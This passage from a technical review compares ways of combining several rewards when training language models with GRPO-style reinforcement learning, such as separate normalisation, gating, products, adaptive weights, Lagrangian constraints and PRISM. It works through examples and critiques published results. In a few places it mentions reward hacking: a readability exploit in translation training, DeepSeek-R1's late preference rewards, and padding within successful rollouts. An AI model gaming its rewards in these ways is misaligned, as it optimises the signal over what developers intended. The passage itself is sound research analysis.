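The problem also depends on the model. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, GRPO improved readability slightly and did not reduce BLEURT. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, BLEURT fell only from 0.59 to 0.57. Larger groups made the problem worse for Sarashina. Increasing the rollouts per prompt from two to six raised readability under GRPO from 0.77 to 0.87 but lowered BLEURT from 0.67 to 0.64.

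Ichihara and colleagues also ran a simpler test with five random seeds, in which a program repeatedly chooses one of 50 options and receives three rewards. Each reward is the option's true value plus noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and a tenth of the first reward is also subtracted from the second. MO-GRPO found good options faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO. But on average all three rewards rank the options in the same order, so the test involves no trade-off. It shows that when rewards are simply added, noise in the least precise one can hide the information in the most precise one, which is a different problem from neglecting an objective.

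### Normalising each reward before adding

MO-GRPO subtracts each reward's own group mean, divides by its own group standard deviation, and then adds the results:

$$A_i^{\text{MO}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is the $k$-th reward of rollout $i$. Each normalised reward has a standard deviation of 1, so if two rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with the sum of the normalised rewards, whatever their original spreads. Switching the unit of length from tokens to thousands of tokens also leaves the advantages unchanged, whereas in a sum of raw rewards it would change the effective weight of length by a factor of 1,000.

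Two separately normalised rewards have equal correlations with the advantage, even if they are correlated with each other, but three or more may not. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards still reinforce each other after separate normalisation. Suppose a developer adds two style scores with a correlation of 0.9 to a correctness reward that is uncorrelated with both. Each style score then has a correlation of 0.87 with the advantage, compared with 0.46 for correctness, because the sum counts nearly the same quality twice.

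Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same separate normalisation and add a step at the end. Their method works as follows:

1. Sample a group of rollouts for each prompt and score every rollout on every reward.
2. Normalise each reward within the group.
3. Multiply the normalised rewards by their weights and add them.
4. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole training batch and divide by their standard deviation.

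The last step keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds more rewards. When Liu and colleagues left it out, some runs failed to converge.

The argument for GDPO starts with an example of two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards. In the top two rows of the table, the first rollout earns neither reward. In the last row, each rollout earns a different one of the two. The GDPO column shows the values before the batch step.

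| Total rewards | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| (0, 2) | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When one of two rollouts earns no reward, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that, with two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Liu and colleagues argue that total rewards of (0, 2) should give a stronger signal than (0, 1), as they do under GDPO and Dr. GRPO. The strength of the signal affects how much weight each prompt gets relative to others, since every method favours the second rollout in both groups.

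Liu and colleagues also count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO produces more than GRPO and Dr. GRPO, and the gap grows with the number of rollouts or rewards. But the additional sets are useful only if their advantages rank the outputs as the developer would, which the count does not measure.

One of their examples is wrong. They consider three rollouts with total rewards of (1, 1, 1), which GRPO turns into three zeros, and state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages if the separate rewards were $r_1 = (1,1,0)$ and $r_2 = (0,0,1)$. Normalising them gives

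$$r_1 \to (0.58,\ 0.58,\ -1.15), \qquad r_2 \to (-0.58,\ -0.58,\ 1.15)$$

With equal weights, the two normalised rewards add up to zero for every rollout. The same happens with any two rewards, pass-or-fail or continuous, whose total is the same for every rollout. If that total is $C$, then $r_2 = C - r_1$, and the normalised rewards are exact opposites. So if two equally weighted rewards give no signal under GRPO because their totals tie, they give none under GDPO either. Unequal weights break the tie under both methods.

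With three rewards, the claim can be true. Suppose four rollouts earn (1,0,0,0) on the first reward, (0,1,0,0) on the second and (0,0,1,1) on the third. Every rollout's total is 1, but the GDPO sums are 0.13 for the first two rollouts and −0.13 for the other two.

The lay summary of *GDPO* for the ICML machine-learning conference gives a similar example, where GRPO assigns the same score to an accurate but long answer and a short but wrong one. If these are the only two answers in the group, GDPO also gives both zero. In a larger group it can score them differently, but it gives more weight to whichever reward has the smaller spread, which may not be accuracy.

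### Results for GDPO

The best-supported comparison is on tool calling, where Liu and colleagues averaged five runs per method. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, using four rollouts per prompt. A correctness reward between −3 and 3 compared the model's tool calls with the correct ones, and a format reward of 0 or 1 checked the structure of the output. The table shows the results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark.

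| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better on both measures with both models, but the gains are modest, and on format the larger model gained only 0.6 points.

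When GRPO was run without dividing by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format, although its correctness reward in training was about as high as with GDPO. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The ranges of the two rewards suggest another explanation. When four rollouts tie on correctness, dividing by the standard deviation scales any difference in format up to a standard deviation of one. Without the division, a format difference produces an advantage of at most 0.75, while correctness can produce advantages of up to 4.5 on other prompts in the same batch.

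In the mathematics experiments, an answer earned a reward of 1 for being correct and another of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 rollouts per prompt and a limit of 8,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, followed by the share of answers longer than 4,000 tokens.

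| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

On AIME, both methods made answers far shorter but less accurate, and accuracy fell less with GDPO. Across all five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate in 10 of 15 comparisons, GRPO was more accurate in 4, and they tied in one. GDPO had fewer overlong answers in all 15. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs for these figures, and the abstract's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" overstates the accuracy results.

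For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods, and correctness fell at first. Correctness then recovered, more so under GDPO. After about 400 steps, it continued to rise under GDPO but began to decline under GRPO, where the longest answers in each batch also became much longer. Liu and colleagues call the decline a partial collapse and attribute it to inaccurate advantages.

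The cause of the later difference is less clear. A reward that is constant within a group has no effect under either method, so when only one reward varies, GRPO and GDPO give the same advantages before GDPO's batch step. After the first 100 steps, almost every answer earned the length reward, so that reward must have been constant in most groups. The later difference must therefore have come from the few groups where both rewards varied, the batch step, changes in the first 100 steps, or chance. Comparing GDPO with a version of GRPO that also has the batch step would help separate these causes.

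Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 programming problems for 400 steps. The main reward was the share of tests passed, and only programs that passed every test could earn a second reward for length. With these two rewards, GDPO raised the pass rate on all four benchmarks by 1.1 to 3.3 points, with about the same share of overlong answers. When they added a third reward for code that ran without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO's share of overlong answers was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower and its share of programs with errors was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower.

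Two other groups tried GDPO on models that work with images. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to describe pictures. Their rewards measured how many of a caption's statements were correct, how much of a reference caption it covered, and how well it was written. When they replaced separate normalisation of each reward with plain GRPO on the sum of the rewards, the model became worse than it had been before training.

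| Captioning model | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Summed rewards | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Separate normalisation | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |

DCScore measures accuracy and completeness, CaptionQA measures how useful a caption is for answering questions, and CapArena ranks captions by preference. Captions became shorter with summed rewards, perhaps because a short caption contains fewer mistakes. The difference is large for a change in normalisation alone, though the table covers only one model and has no repeated runs.

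Chen and colleagues trained models to write down the relevant facts before answering questions about images. Models trained with GDPO were on average about 2 points more accurate than those trained with GRPO. In most settings, rewards fell sharply near the end of training under GRPO but not under GDPO. The experiment used one seed, and Chen and colleagues leave it to future work to determine which part of GDPO made the difference.

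### The cost of separate normalisation

Dividing by a small standard deviation makes small differences large. Suppose eight answers have lengths from 400 to 407 tokens, one token apart. After normalisation, the shortest and longest get +1.43 and −1.43 from the length term, the same as if the lengths had run from 400 to 1,100 in steps of 100. Scores from a learned judge have the same problem, because random variation between equally good answers is scaled to the same spread as real differences in quality. The code for MO-GRPO adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation, but this only helps when the standard deviation is about that small.

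Rare failures get very large advantages for the same reason. If one rollout in a group of $G$ fails a format check and the rest pass, its normalised format reward is

$$-\frac{G-1}{\sqrt{G}}$$

If only one rollout in a group fails the format check, its standardized format reward is about −2.5 in a group of eight and −3.75 in a group of 16. If no rollout fails, the format reward has no effect, so a single failure takes it from zero to the largest magnitude a pass-or-fail reward can have in the group.

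How much this matters depends on the other rewards and on the weight. The table gives the advantage of the rollout that fails the format check, assuming its answer is correct, in a group of eight with either eight or four correct answers. For separate normalisation, λ multiplies the normalised format reward, and the values are from before any batch step.

| Method | All correct, λ = 1 | All correct, λ = 0.1 | Half correct, λ = 1 | Half correct, λ = 0.1 |
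|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −2.47 | −2.47 | −0.72 | +0.79 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.88 | −0.09 | −0.38 | +0.41 |
| Separate normalisation | −2.47 | −0.25 | −1.54 | +0.69 |

When all the answers in a group are correct, or none are, only the format reward varies, so GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels the format weight λ. Normalising each reward separately before weighting preserves λ, which is an advantage over GRPO.

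With λ = 1 and half the answers correct, separate normalisation gives the correct answer with the bad format −1.54, while the wrong answers with a good format get −0.58. GRPO gives both −0.72. Equal weights after normalisation therefore favour the reward that varies less, which here is format, though for most tasks the developer would have wanted correctness to count more. A smaller weight on the format reward corrects the ranking in this example, but Liu and colleagues found that moderate changes in weight often had little effect on the trained model.

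The brevity example with four answers has the same problem. Its correctness rewards have 1.47 times the standard deviation of its length rewards, so separate normalisation with equal weights is equivalent to setting λ to 1.47 in the original sum. The correct answer with 900 tokens then gets −0.90, which is lower than the −0.55 for the wrong answer with 100 tokens. A common scale gives the rewards equal influence, but a developer who adds a brevity term usually wants brevity to count less than correctness.

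Separate normalisation can also remove a useful signal. If a group has two answers, one correct and the other wrong but slightly shorter, their two normalised rewards are exact opposites. With equal weights they cancel, even if the lengths differ by a single token. Applying GRPO to the summed rewards would favour the correct answer as long as the length term was small.

Something similar may have happened when Ichihara and colleagues trained models to follow general instructions. One reward was a learned preference score, which tends to favour long answers, and the other was highest when an answer was about as long as a reference. For Qwen2.5, GRPO raised the preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left them at 5.51 and 0.44, close to their starting values. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying close to the base model as the best outcome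 when two important rewards conflict, but a developer who trained the model to improve it might disagree.

GDPO's batch-level normalization can partly undo this cancellation when the rewards conflict on nearly every prompt. The standard deviation of the whole batch is then small, and dividing by it makes the remaining differences large again, as in GRPO. If the rewards conflict on only a few prompts, the sums for those prompts stay small compared with the rest of the batch.

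Any division by a group's own standard deviation changes the balance between prompts, which can affect the final model as well as training speed. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculates where training settles when the added reward is a bonus for diverse answers. Dividing by the standard deviation moved that point by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and trained models with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the prediction. The paper therefore uses advantages without the division throughout.

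A developer can also measure each reward's spread once and use it throughout training, so that a difference of seven tokens stays small in every group. Ichihara and colleagues did this with the mean and standard deviation of both translation rewards, estimated on the 2021 data. This also prevented the readability exploit, with results only slightly below MO-GRPO's. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group.

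They object that the statistics vary with the kind of text, which could make training unstable. For Llama, average readability was 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media posts. The standard deviations varied much less, from 0.16 to 0.23. A developer could therefore subtract each group's mean, which removes the differences in average readability, and divide by a fixed standard deviation for each reward. The spread will still change as the model learns, so the developer needs to remeasure it periodically.

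## Giving the main reward priority: weights, conditions, schedules and constraints

The simplest way to prioritize correctness over brevity is to keep the brevity bonus smaller than the reward for correctness. If a correct answer earns 1 and the bonus never exceeds 0.5, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. Accuracy can still fall, because training reinforces approaches to a problem, and each approach produces a correct answer only some of the time. A short approach that is correct less often can therefore earn a higher average reward than a longer, more reliable one.

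### How much accuracy a fixed weight gives up

Suppose a model can stay within a length limit and be correct with probability $p_s$, or exceed the limit and be correct with probability $p_l$. If staying within the limit earns a bonus of λ, short answers earn $p_s + \lambda$ on average and long ones earn $p_l$. Long answers earn more only if

$$p_l - p_s > \lambda$$

If λ = 0.5 and a model is correct in 45% of its short answers and 90% of its long ones, its average reward is 0.95 for short answers and 0.90 for long ones. Training can then push the model toward short answers and halve its accuracy, even though no wrong answer earns more than a correct one.

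Liu and colleagues tested whether lowering the weight on a length reward protects accuracy. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with the weight on correctness fixed at 1 and the weight on a 4,000-token limit set to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. On AIME, lowering the length weight to 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points under GDPO. The share did not consistently increase from 0.75 to 0.5, and it clearly rose only at 0.25.

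They conclude that a model often maximises the easier reward whatever the weights. The inequality suggests instead that the weights they tested were too high. At a weight of 0.5, exceeding the limit is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by 50 percentage points, which is true of few problems. Weights below 0.25 might have worked, but the sweep did not include them.

Normalisation makes the weight even less effective. Under GRPO, the weight cancels out in any group where all the answers are correct or all are wrong. Under GDPO, the required gain in accuracy is λ times the ratio of the accuracy reward's standard deviation to the second reward's. If half the answers are correct and 95% meet the limit, that ratio is about 2.3, so with a weight of 0.5 the required gain is more than 100 percentage points.

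A second weight sweep gave stranger results. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a variant of GRPO. For each problem they generated three complete answers, then made nine shorter attempts by cutting each one off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its reasoning and having the model answer immediately. Only correct answers earned the length reward, which ran from 0.05 for the longest to 1.19 for the shortest. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

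| Length weight | Accuracy weight | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 58.9% | 4,765 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 62.4% | 4,547 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 61.8% | 3,243 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 60.3% | 4,482 |

Outputs were long when the length weight was either well below or well above the accuracy weight. Han and colleagues call both cases reward hacking. They argue that with a low length weight, the model writes more because longer reasoning is more often correct. With a high length weight, they argue, accuracy still dominates because its reward jumps between 0 and 1, while the length reward has a smaller range.

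The second explanation doesn't fit the paper's formula. Whenever two correct answers differ in length, the length reward spans 1.14 points, more than the accuracy reward, and the weight of 1.5 raises that to 1.71. Neither explanation accounts for why a length reward would produce longer answers than no length reward. The table gives one result per setting and doesn't report variation between training runs, so erratic training may account for much of the pattern. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a weight between two good settings is good, or that a higher weight gives shorter outputs.

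### Paying the bonus only for success

Gating makes the auxiliary reward depend on the main one. With a threshold $t$, the total becomes

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{main}} + \lambda R_{\text{aux}} & \text{if } R_{\text{main}} \ge t \\ R_{\text{main}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example with short and long answers, short ones now earn $(1+\lambda)p_s$, so long ones earn more if

$$p_l > (1+\lambda)\,p_s$$

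The condition is now a ratio, which makes the rule more lenient towards long answers on hard problems. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 10% of the time with short answers and 30% with long ones, and an easy problem 90% of the time with short answers and 98% with long ones. A plain bonus of 0.25 favours short answers on both problems. A gated bonus of either 0.25 or 1 favours long answers on the hard problem and short answers on the easy one.

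Liu and colleagues' results show this pattern. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, they replaced the plain length bonus with one given only to correct answers, at a weight of 1. The table gives accuracy, then the share of answers longer than 4,000 tokens. The last column is a simple average over their five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | MATH | AIME | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% / 26.0% | 55.4% / 85.6% | 68.0% / 54.2% |
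| GRPO, plain bonus | 94.1% / 0.5% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 68.3% / 0.9% |
| GRPO, gated bonus | 93.2% / 2.7% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 68.3% / 10.7% |
| GDPO, plain bonus | 93.9% / 0.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 68.9% / 0.2% |
| GDPO, gated bonus | 93.9% / 1.4% | 57.7% / 12.3% | 70.3% / 4.9% |

With the gate, the model wrote many more long answers on AIME, which is hard, and only a few more on MATH, which it mostly solves. Under GDPO, AIME accuracy rose by 4.6 points and passed the untrained model's. Unlike reweighting the plain bonus, adding the gate also prevented most of the early drop in correctness that the bonus had caused, and it meant that lower weights allowed steadily more overlong answers, as a developer would expect.

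Under GRPO, the gate allowed even more long answers but did not raise average accuracy. When a group contains a single correct answer, GRPO gives that answer the same advantage whether it is short or long, as in the earlier example with two rollouts, while GDPO gives it twice as much advantage if it is short as if it is long. This difference fits the larger share of overlong answers under GRPO, but it doesn't explain why the extra length did not raise accuracy. No spread between runs is reported for these results either.

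Han and colleagues also found that it helped to give the length reward only for correct answers. When they gave it for wrong answers too, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 60.2% and the average length rose from 2,710 tokens to 4,658.

A gated reward does not distinguish between failed rollouts, which matters when success is rare. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, 44% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer and 37% contain exactly one. Under GRPO, a gated bonus can influence the update in only the remaining 19%. This matters little when the bonus is for brevity, because a developer has little reason to shorten failed attempts at hard problems.

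Gating a reward that helps the model succeed can seriously hurt training. Credit for partial progress in a proof is most useful when every attempt in a group fails, and a gate would remove it from those groups. The same applies to a format reward if the scoring program can only read answers in the right format. A developer should therefore gate rewards that compete with the main one, but not rewards that help the model earn it. When the main reward has intermediate values, such as the share of tests passed, setting the gate at a lower threshold is a compromise.

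A gate also leaves room for padding inside successful rollouts, like the extra turns in the video experiments.

### Multiplying the rewards

Some developers multiply the rewards instead:

$$R = R_{\text{main}}\,(1 + \lambda R_{\text{aux}})$$

If the main reward is 0 or 1, multiplying it by a bonus factor is the same as adding a gated bonus. With other values, multiplication can reverse the intended priority. With λ = 1, a short program that passes 60% of its tests earns 1.2, while a long program that passes all of them earns 1. For ten tests, λ has to stay below 0.11 to ensure that ten passes always beat nine. If the main reward is negative, such as −3 for a bad tool call, a bonus for good formatting lowers the total further. Shifting the main reward so that its minimum is 0 before multiplying prevents this.

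Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, combined correctness with a score for conciseness this way. A separate 3-billion-parameter model rated each solution from 0.1 to 1, taking into account repetition and irrelevant steps as well as length. Their reward is

$$R = R_{\text{main}}\,[1 + \alpha c\,(s + d)]$$

where $c$ is the conciseness score and α is a fixed weight. The coefficient $s$ falls from 1 to about 0.37 during training, and $d$ rises from 1 to 2.72 with the share of correct answers in the group, so the bonus is larger on easier problems.

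Replacing the product with a weighted sum lowered the correctness reward on 1,643 validation problems by 9.8%. This supports the product, but the sum may have been a weak baseline. If it kept the same coefficients, with α = 1, a wrong answer with the best conciseness score earned at least 1.37 points, which is about the most a correct answer with the worst conciseness score could earn. A sum with a much smaller weight on conciseness might have reduced correctness less.

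The comparison with other length rewards used Qwen2.5-7B. The Kimi formula, from the Kimi k1.5 technical report, calculates 0.5 minus each answer's relative length in its group, where 0 is the shortest answer and 1 the longest. Correct answers always receive this value, and wrong answers receive it only when it is negative.

| Reward | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AMC-23 | GPQA | Average accuracy | Tokens |
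|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 78.2% | 39.2% | 42.5% | 29.8% | 39.3% | 745 |
| With Kimi formula | 66.4% | 33.2% | 47.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% | 424 |
| With product | 76.0% | 37.7% | 55.0% | 36.9% | 42.5% | 597 |

The average also includes AIME 2025, where the product and correctness alone both scored 6.7%. Wang and colleagues report a relative accuracy improvement of 8.1%, or 3.2 points. All of the gain comes from AMC-23, which has only 40 problems, and GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. The product did much better than the Kimi formula overall, but the evidence that it improves on correctness alone is weak.

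Their proof doesn't support their claim that a conciseness bonus makes the gradient estimate less noisy if concise answers tend to be correct. The weight that minimises the noise in the proof is negative, so the result would apply to a penalty for conciseness. With the positive weight they use, the same equations give more noise.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong et al., 2026) compared sums and products of rewards under GRPO and found that neither was consistently better. On GPQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B used the correct format in 37% of its answers before training, 77% after training on the sum and 38% after training on the product. The product rewards correct format only when the answer is also right, and the model seldom answered these questions correctly. On tool calling, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 88% correct format with the product and 64% with the sum. In tests of helpfulness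 and safety, the two methods performed almost the same.

### Changing the weight during training

A developer can also give the main reward priority by adding the second reward later in training. *Kimi k1.5* trained without its length penalty at first and then applied it at a constant weight, because the penalty could slow early training. A model that is still learning to solve problems may need long attempts, and a length penalty makes those less likely before the model has learned what to cut.

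*DeepSeek-R1* also reports introducing a reward late, but for a different reason. In the second reinforcement-learning stage, DeepSeek-AI used preference rewards from learned reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. A late start limits how many updates a flawed reward can influence but does not correct the reward, so the developer also has to decide when to stop training.

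Wang and colleagues instead reduced the bonus over time. Removing the falling coefficient lowered their correctness reward by 3.9%. Only part of the bonus declines, so the schedule is milder than it looks. In a group where half the answers are correct, the multiplier on the conciseness score falls 24%, from 2.65 to 2.02.

Under GRPO, reducing a bonus's weight from 1 to 0.01 doesn't weaken its effect in groups where every answer is correct, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. To phase out the bonus, the developer has to set its weight to exactly zero, omit the division, or apply the weight after normalising each reward.

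A schedule can also follow the rewards themselves. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, set the weights at each step from the coefficient of variation, which is a reward's standard deviation divided by its mean:

$$w_k = \frac{\sigma_k/\mu_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j/\mu_j}$$

They compute it over the whole batch, after shifting any reward that can be negative. The idea is that once nearly all outputs earn a given reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise, so the weight should move to a reward the model is still learning.

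For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate $p$, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. If 20% of answers are correct and 90% have the right format, the coefficients are 2 and 0.33, and correctness gets 86% of the weight. If the two pass rates are swapped, format gets 86% instead. SAW therefore gives more weight to whichever reward is currently harder to earn, which may not be the main one.

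In their tool-calling experiments, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the weight then moved to format. To keep more weight on correctness, a developer can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, as He and colleagues suggest, but this brings back the problem of choosing fixed values.

SAW's improvements were small. On tool calling, it raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 32.6% to 33.5% under GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% under GDPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.1 points under GRPO and 1.0 under GDPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, the total score for quality and conciseness rose from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 under GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 under GDPO, but the same language model judged the summaries in training and in the final test. The results are averages of four evaluation runs, so they don't show how much separate training runs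 would vary. The experiments covered only pairs of rewards.

SAW added less than 3% to the time per step, while a gradient-based method of setting the weights, which performed about as well, added at least 159%. Under GRPO, SAW still needs rewards on a common scale. Multiplying a reward by ten leaves its coefficient of variation unchanged, so its weight stays the same while its influence grows tenfold.

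### Setting a limit and letting the weight adjust

Often a developer knows what result is acceptable but not which weight will produce it. A constraint states the result directly. Let $J_{\text{main}}$ be the average main reward and $C$ the share of overlong answers, and suppose the developer wants the highest $J_{\text{main}}$ for which $C$ is at most $d$. The standard method combines the two in a Lagrangian:

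$$L(\theta,\lambda) = J_{\text{main}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(C(\theta) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Training the model raises $L$, while updates to λ lower it. For a fixed λ, the model trains on the main reward minus λ for each overlong answer, because the constant $\lambda d$ does not affect the gradient. The derivative of $L$ with respect to λ is $-(C-d)$, so a downhill step of size η gives

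$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big)$$

The weight rises while the model violates the limit and falls once it complies. If training settles with the limit just met, the final weight λ is roughly how much main reward the model would gain if the developer relaxed the limit by one unit. At λ = 0.3, for example, allowing one more percentage point of overlong answers would raise accuracy by about 0.3 points.

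The weight λ can badly overshoot. Suppose that 60% of answers are overlong, the limit is 10% and η is 0.05. The weight rises by 0.025 per step and reaches 0.5 after 20 steps if the share of overlong answers has not yet changed. Once the share drops below the limit, the weight can fall by at most 0.005 per step, even if no answer is overlong, so it needs at least 100 steps to return to zero. The penalty stays in force during those steps, although the violation has ended. Using a smaller η or capping λ reduces the overshoot.

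A cap on the weight also matters if the model cannot meet the limit, because without one the weight keeps rising until the auxiliary reward overwhelms the main one. A constraint on the auxiliary reward therefore gives that reward priority until the model satisfies the constraint. To put correctness first, the developer can instead reward brevity and set a floor on accuracy, so that the weight on correctness rises whenever accuracy is below the floor.

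Under GRPO, the multiplier λ has the same problem as a fading bonus. In groups where every answer is correct, lowering λ does not reduce the pressure on length. Normalising each reward separately before applying λ, or not dividing by the group's standard deviation, again avoids this.

Constraints were applied to language-model rewards before GRPO became popular. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) studied rewards that combine several learned scores. Each score tracked output quality only up to a point, which depended on how the scores were correlated. Raising a score past that point made the outputs worse, so the paper used Lagrange multipliers as changing weights to keep each score within its useful range. Unlike a length limit, this kind of constraint holds back a reward that the developer wants only in moderation. *Safe RLHF*, also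 from 2023, adjusted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness during training.

Liang and colleagues describe constrained methods as often unstable and hard to optimise, but they do not test one. The overshoot above gives some reason to believe them. A constraint also applies to an average, so a model can meet a 10% limit while a few of its outputs never end.

### Training separate policies and combining them

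Liang and colleagues propose PRISM, which trains a separate policy for each reward instead of combining the rewards before the update. It also trains a policy that learns what bad outputs look like. All the policies share a single network, and a short learned prefix selects which policy the network runs. Training the policy for bad outputs updates only its own prefix, so the shared network does not change.

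The program combines them each time it samples a token. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. PRISM adds the logits $z_k$ of the reward policies and subtracts those of the bad-output policy, $z^-$:

$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k - \gamma z^-, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

The developer can change the weights $\alpha_k$ and γ after training. In a test on tool calling, the weights were 0.55 for one reward policy, 0.25 for each of two others and 0.05 for the bad-output policy. The scores for correctness, format and reasoning length were each highest when the policy for that reward had the weight of 0.55.

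PRISM is derived from an objective that takes a weighted sum of the rewards and subtracts a KL penalty and a penalty for failing any of them. In theory, combining the separately trained policies gives the best policy for this objective. The developer must still set the rewards' priority by choosing the weights, but can change them without retraining. In practice, the result holds only approximately, because it applies to complete outputs and PRISM combines the policies one token at a time.

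On science questions, PRISM had the best overall score with all three models. Most of its 17.8-point lead with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B came from correct formatting. On GPQA, 81% of its answers were correctly formatted, compared with at most 28% for the other methods. Its accuracy was 33.0%, compared with at most 30.8% for the others and 25% for random guessing.

PRISM's reported 8.0-point lead with Qwen2.5-1.5B is miscalculated. Elsewhere in the table, each benchmark's average is the mean of format, accuracy and the share of answers that satisfy both. PRISM's GPQA average should be 47.6 by that formula, not the printed 58.5, which reduces its overall lead to about 2.6 points. The lead with Qwen2.5-3B was 0.6 points. On tool calling, PRISM scored 53.5% on the benchmark's own accuracy measure, and GDPO scored 52.1%.

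PRISM also needs more computation per token because the network processes every policy's version of the context, and three rewards require four versions. Liang and colleagues report near-optimal performance after about 3,000 steps, compared with more than 6,000 for the other methods, but generation with four versions can take up to four times the computation per step. The method suits a developer who needs several tradeoffs from one model, though a gated bonus is simpler if one tradeoff is enough.

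### A choice for accuracy and brevity

Suppose a model solves 60% of its training problems but often writes more than it needs to. A developer could first train it on correctness alone until accuracy levels off, then add a bonus for correct answers within a length limit. The developer would set the limit so that about half of the correct answers already meet it, which makes the bonus vary within many groups from the start. They would normalise each reward separately, then give the bonus a weight of 0.25.

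With a limit of 500 tokens, two answers in the group of four from the beginning get the bonus: the correct ones with 300 and 400 tokens. The correct answer with 900 tokens and the wrong answer with 100 tokens do not. The table shows the advantages in that group and in another group of four, where every answer is correct and two meet the limit. The last column leaves out GDPO's batch step.

| Group and answer | GRPO on the sum | Separate normalisation |
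|---|---|---|
| One wrong: correct, within limit | +0.63 | +0.72 |
| One wrong: correct, over limit | +0.21 | +0.28 |
| One wrong: wrong | −1.47 | −1.72 |
| All correct: within limit | +0.87 | +0.22 |
| All correct: over limit | −0.87 | −0.22 |

In the group with a wrong answer, both methods still reinforce the long correct answer, which the plain length penalty suppressed at λ = 1. But when all the answers are correct, GRPO penalises long answers four times as strongly as separate normalisation does.

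At the start, 60% of answers earn the correctness reward and 30% earn the bonus. At those rates, a weight of 0.25 favours a long answer if it is at least 27% more likely to be correct than a short one, for example 51% compared with 40%. A developer who would not accept that loss of correctness would need a lower weight.

The last safeguard is a simple constraint on accuracy. The developer measures accuracy on held-out problems before adding the bonus, sets the bonus's weight to zero if accuracy later falls more than two points below that level, and restores the weight after accuracy recovers. The hardest problems need a separate minimum accuracy, because long answers help most on these problems and a drop in accuracy on them barely changes the overall average.

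## Choosing the training algorithm and where the second objective enters

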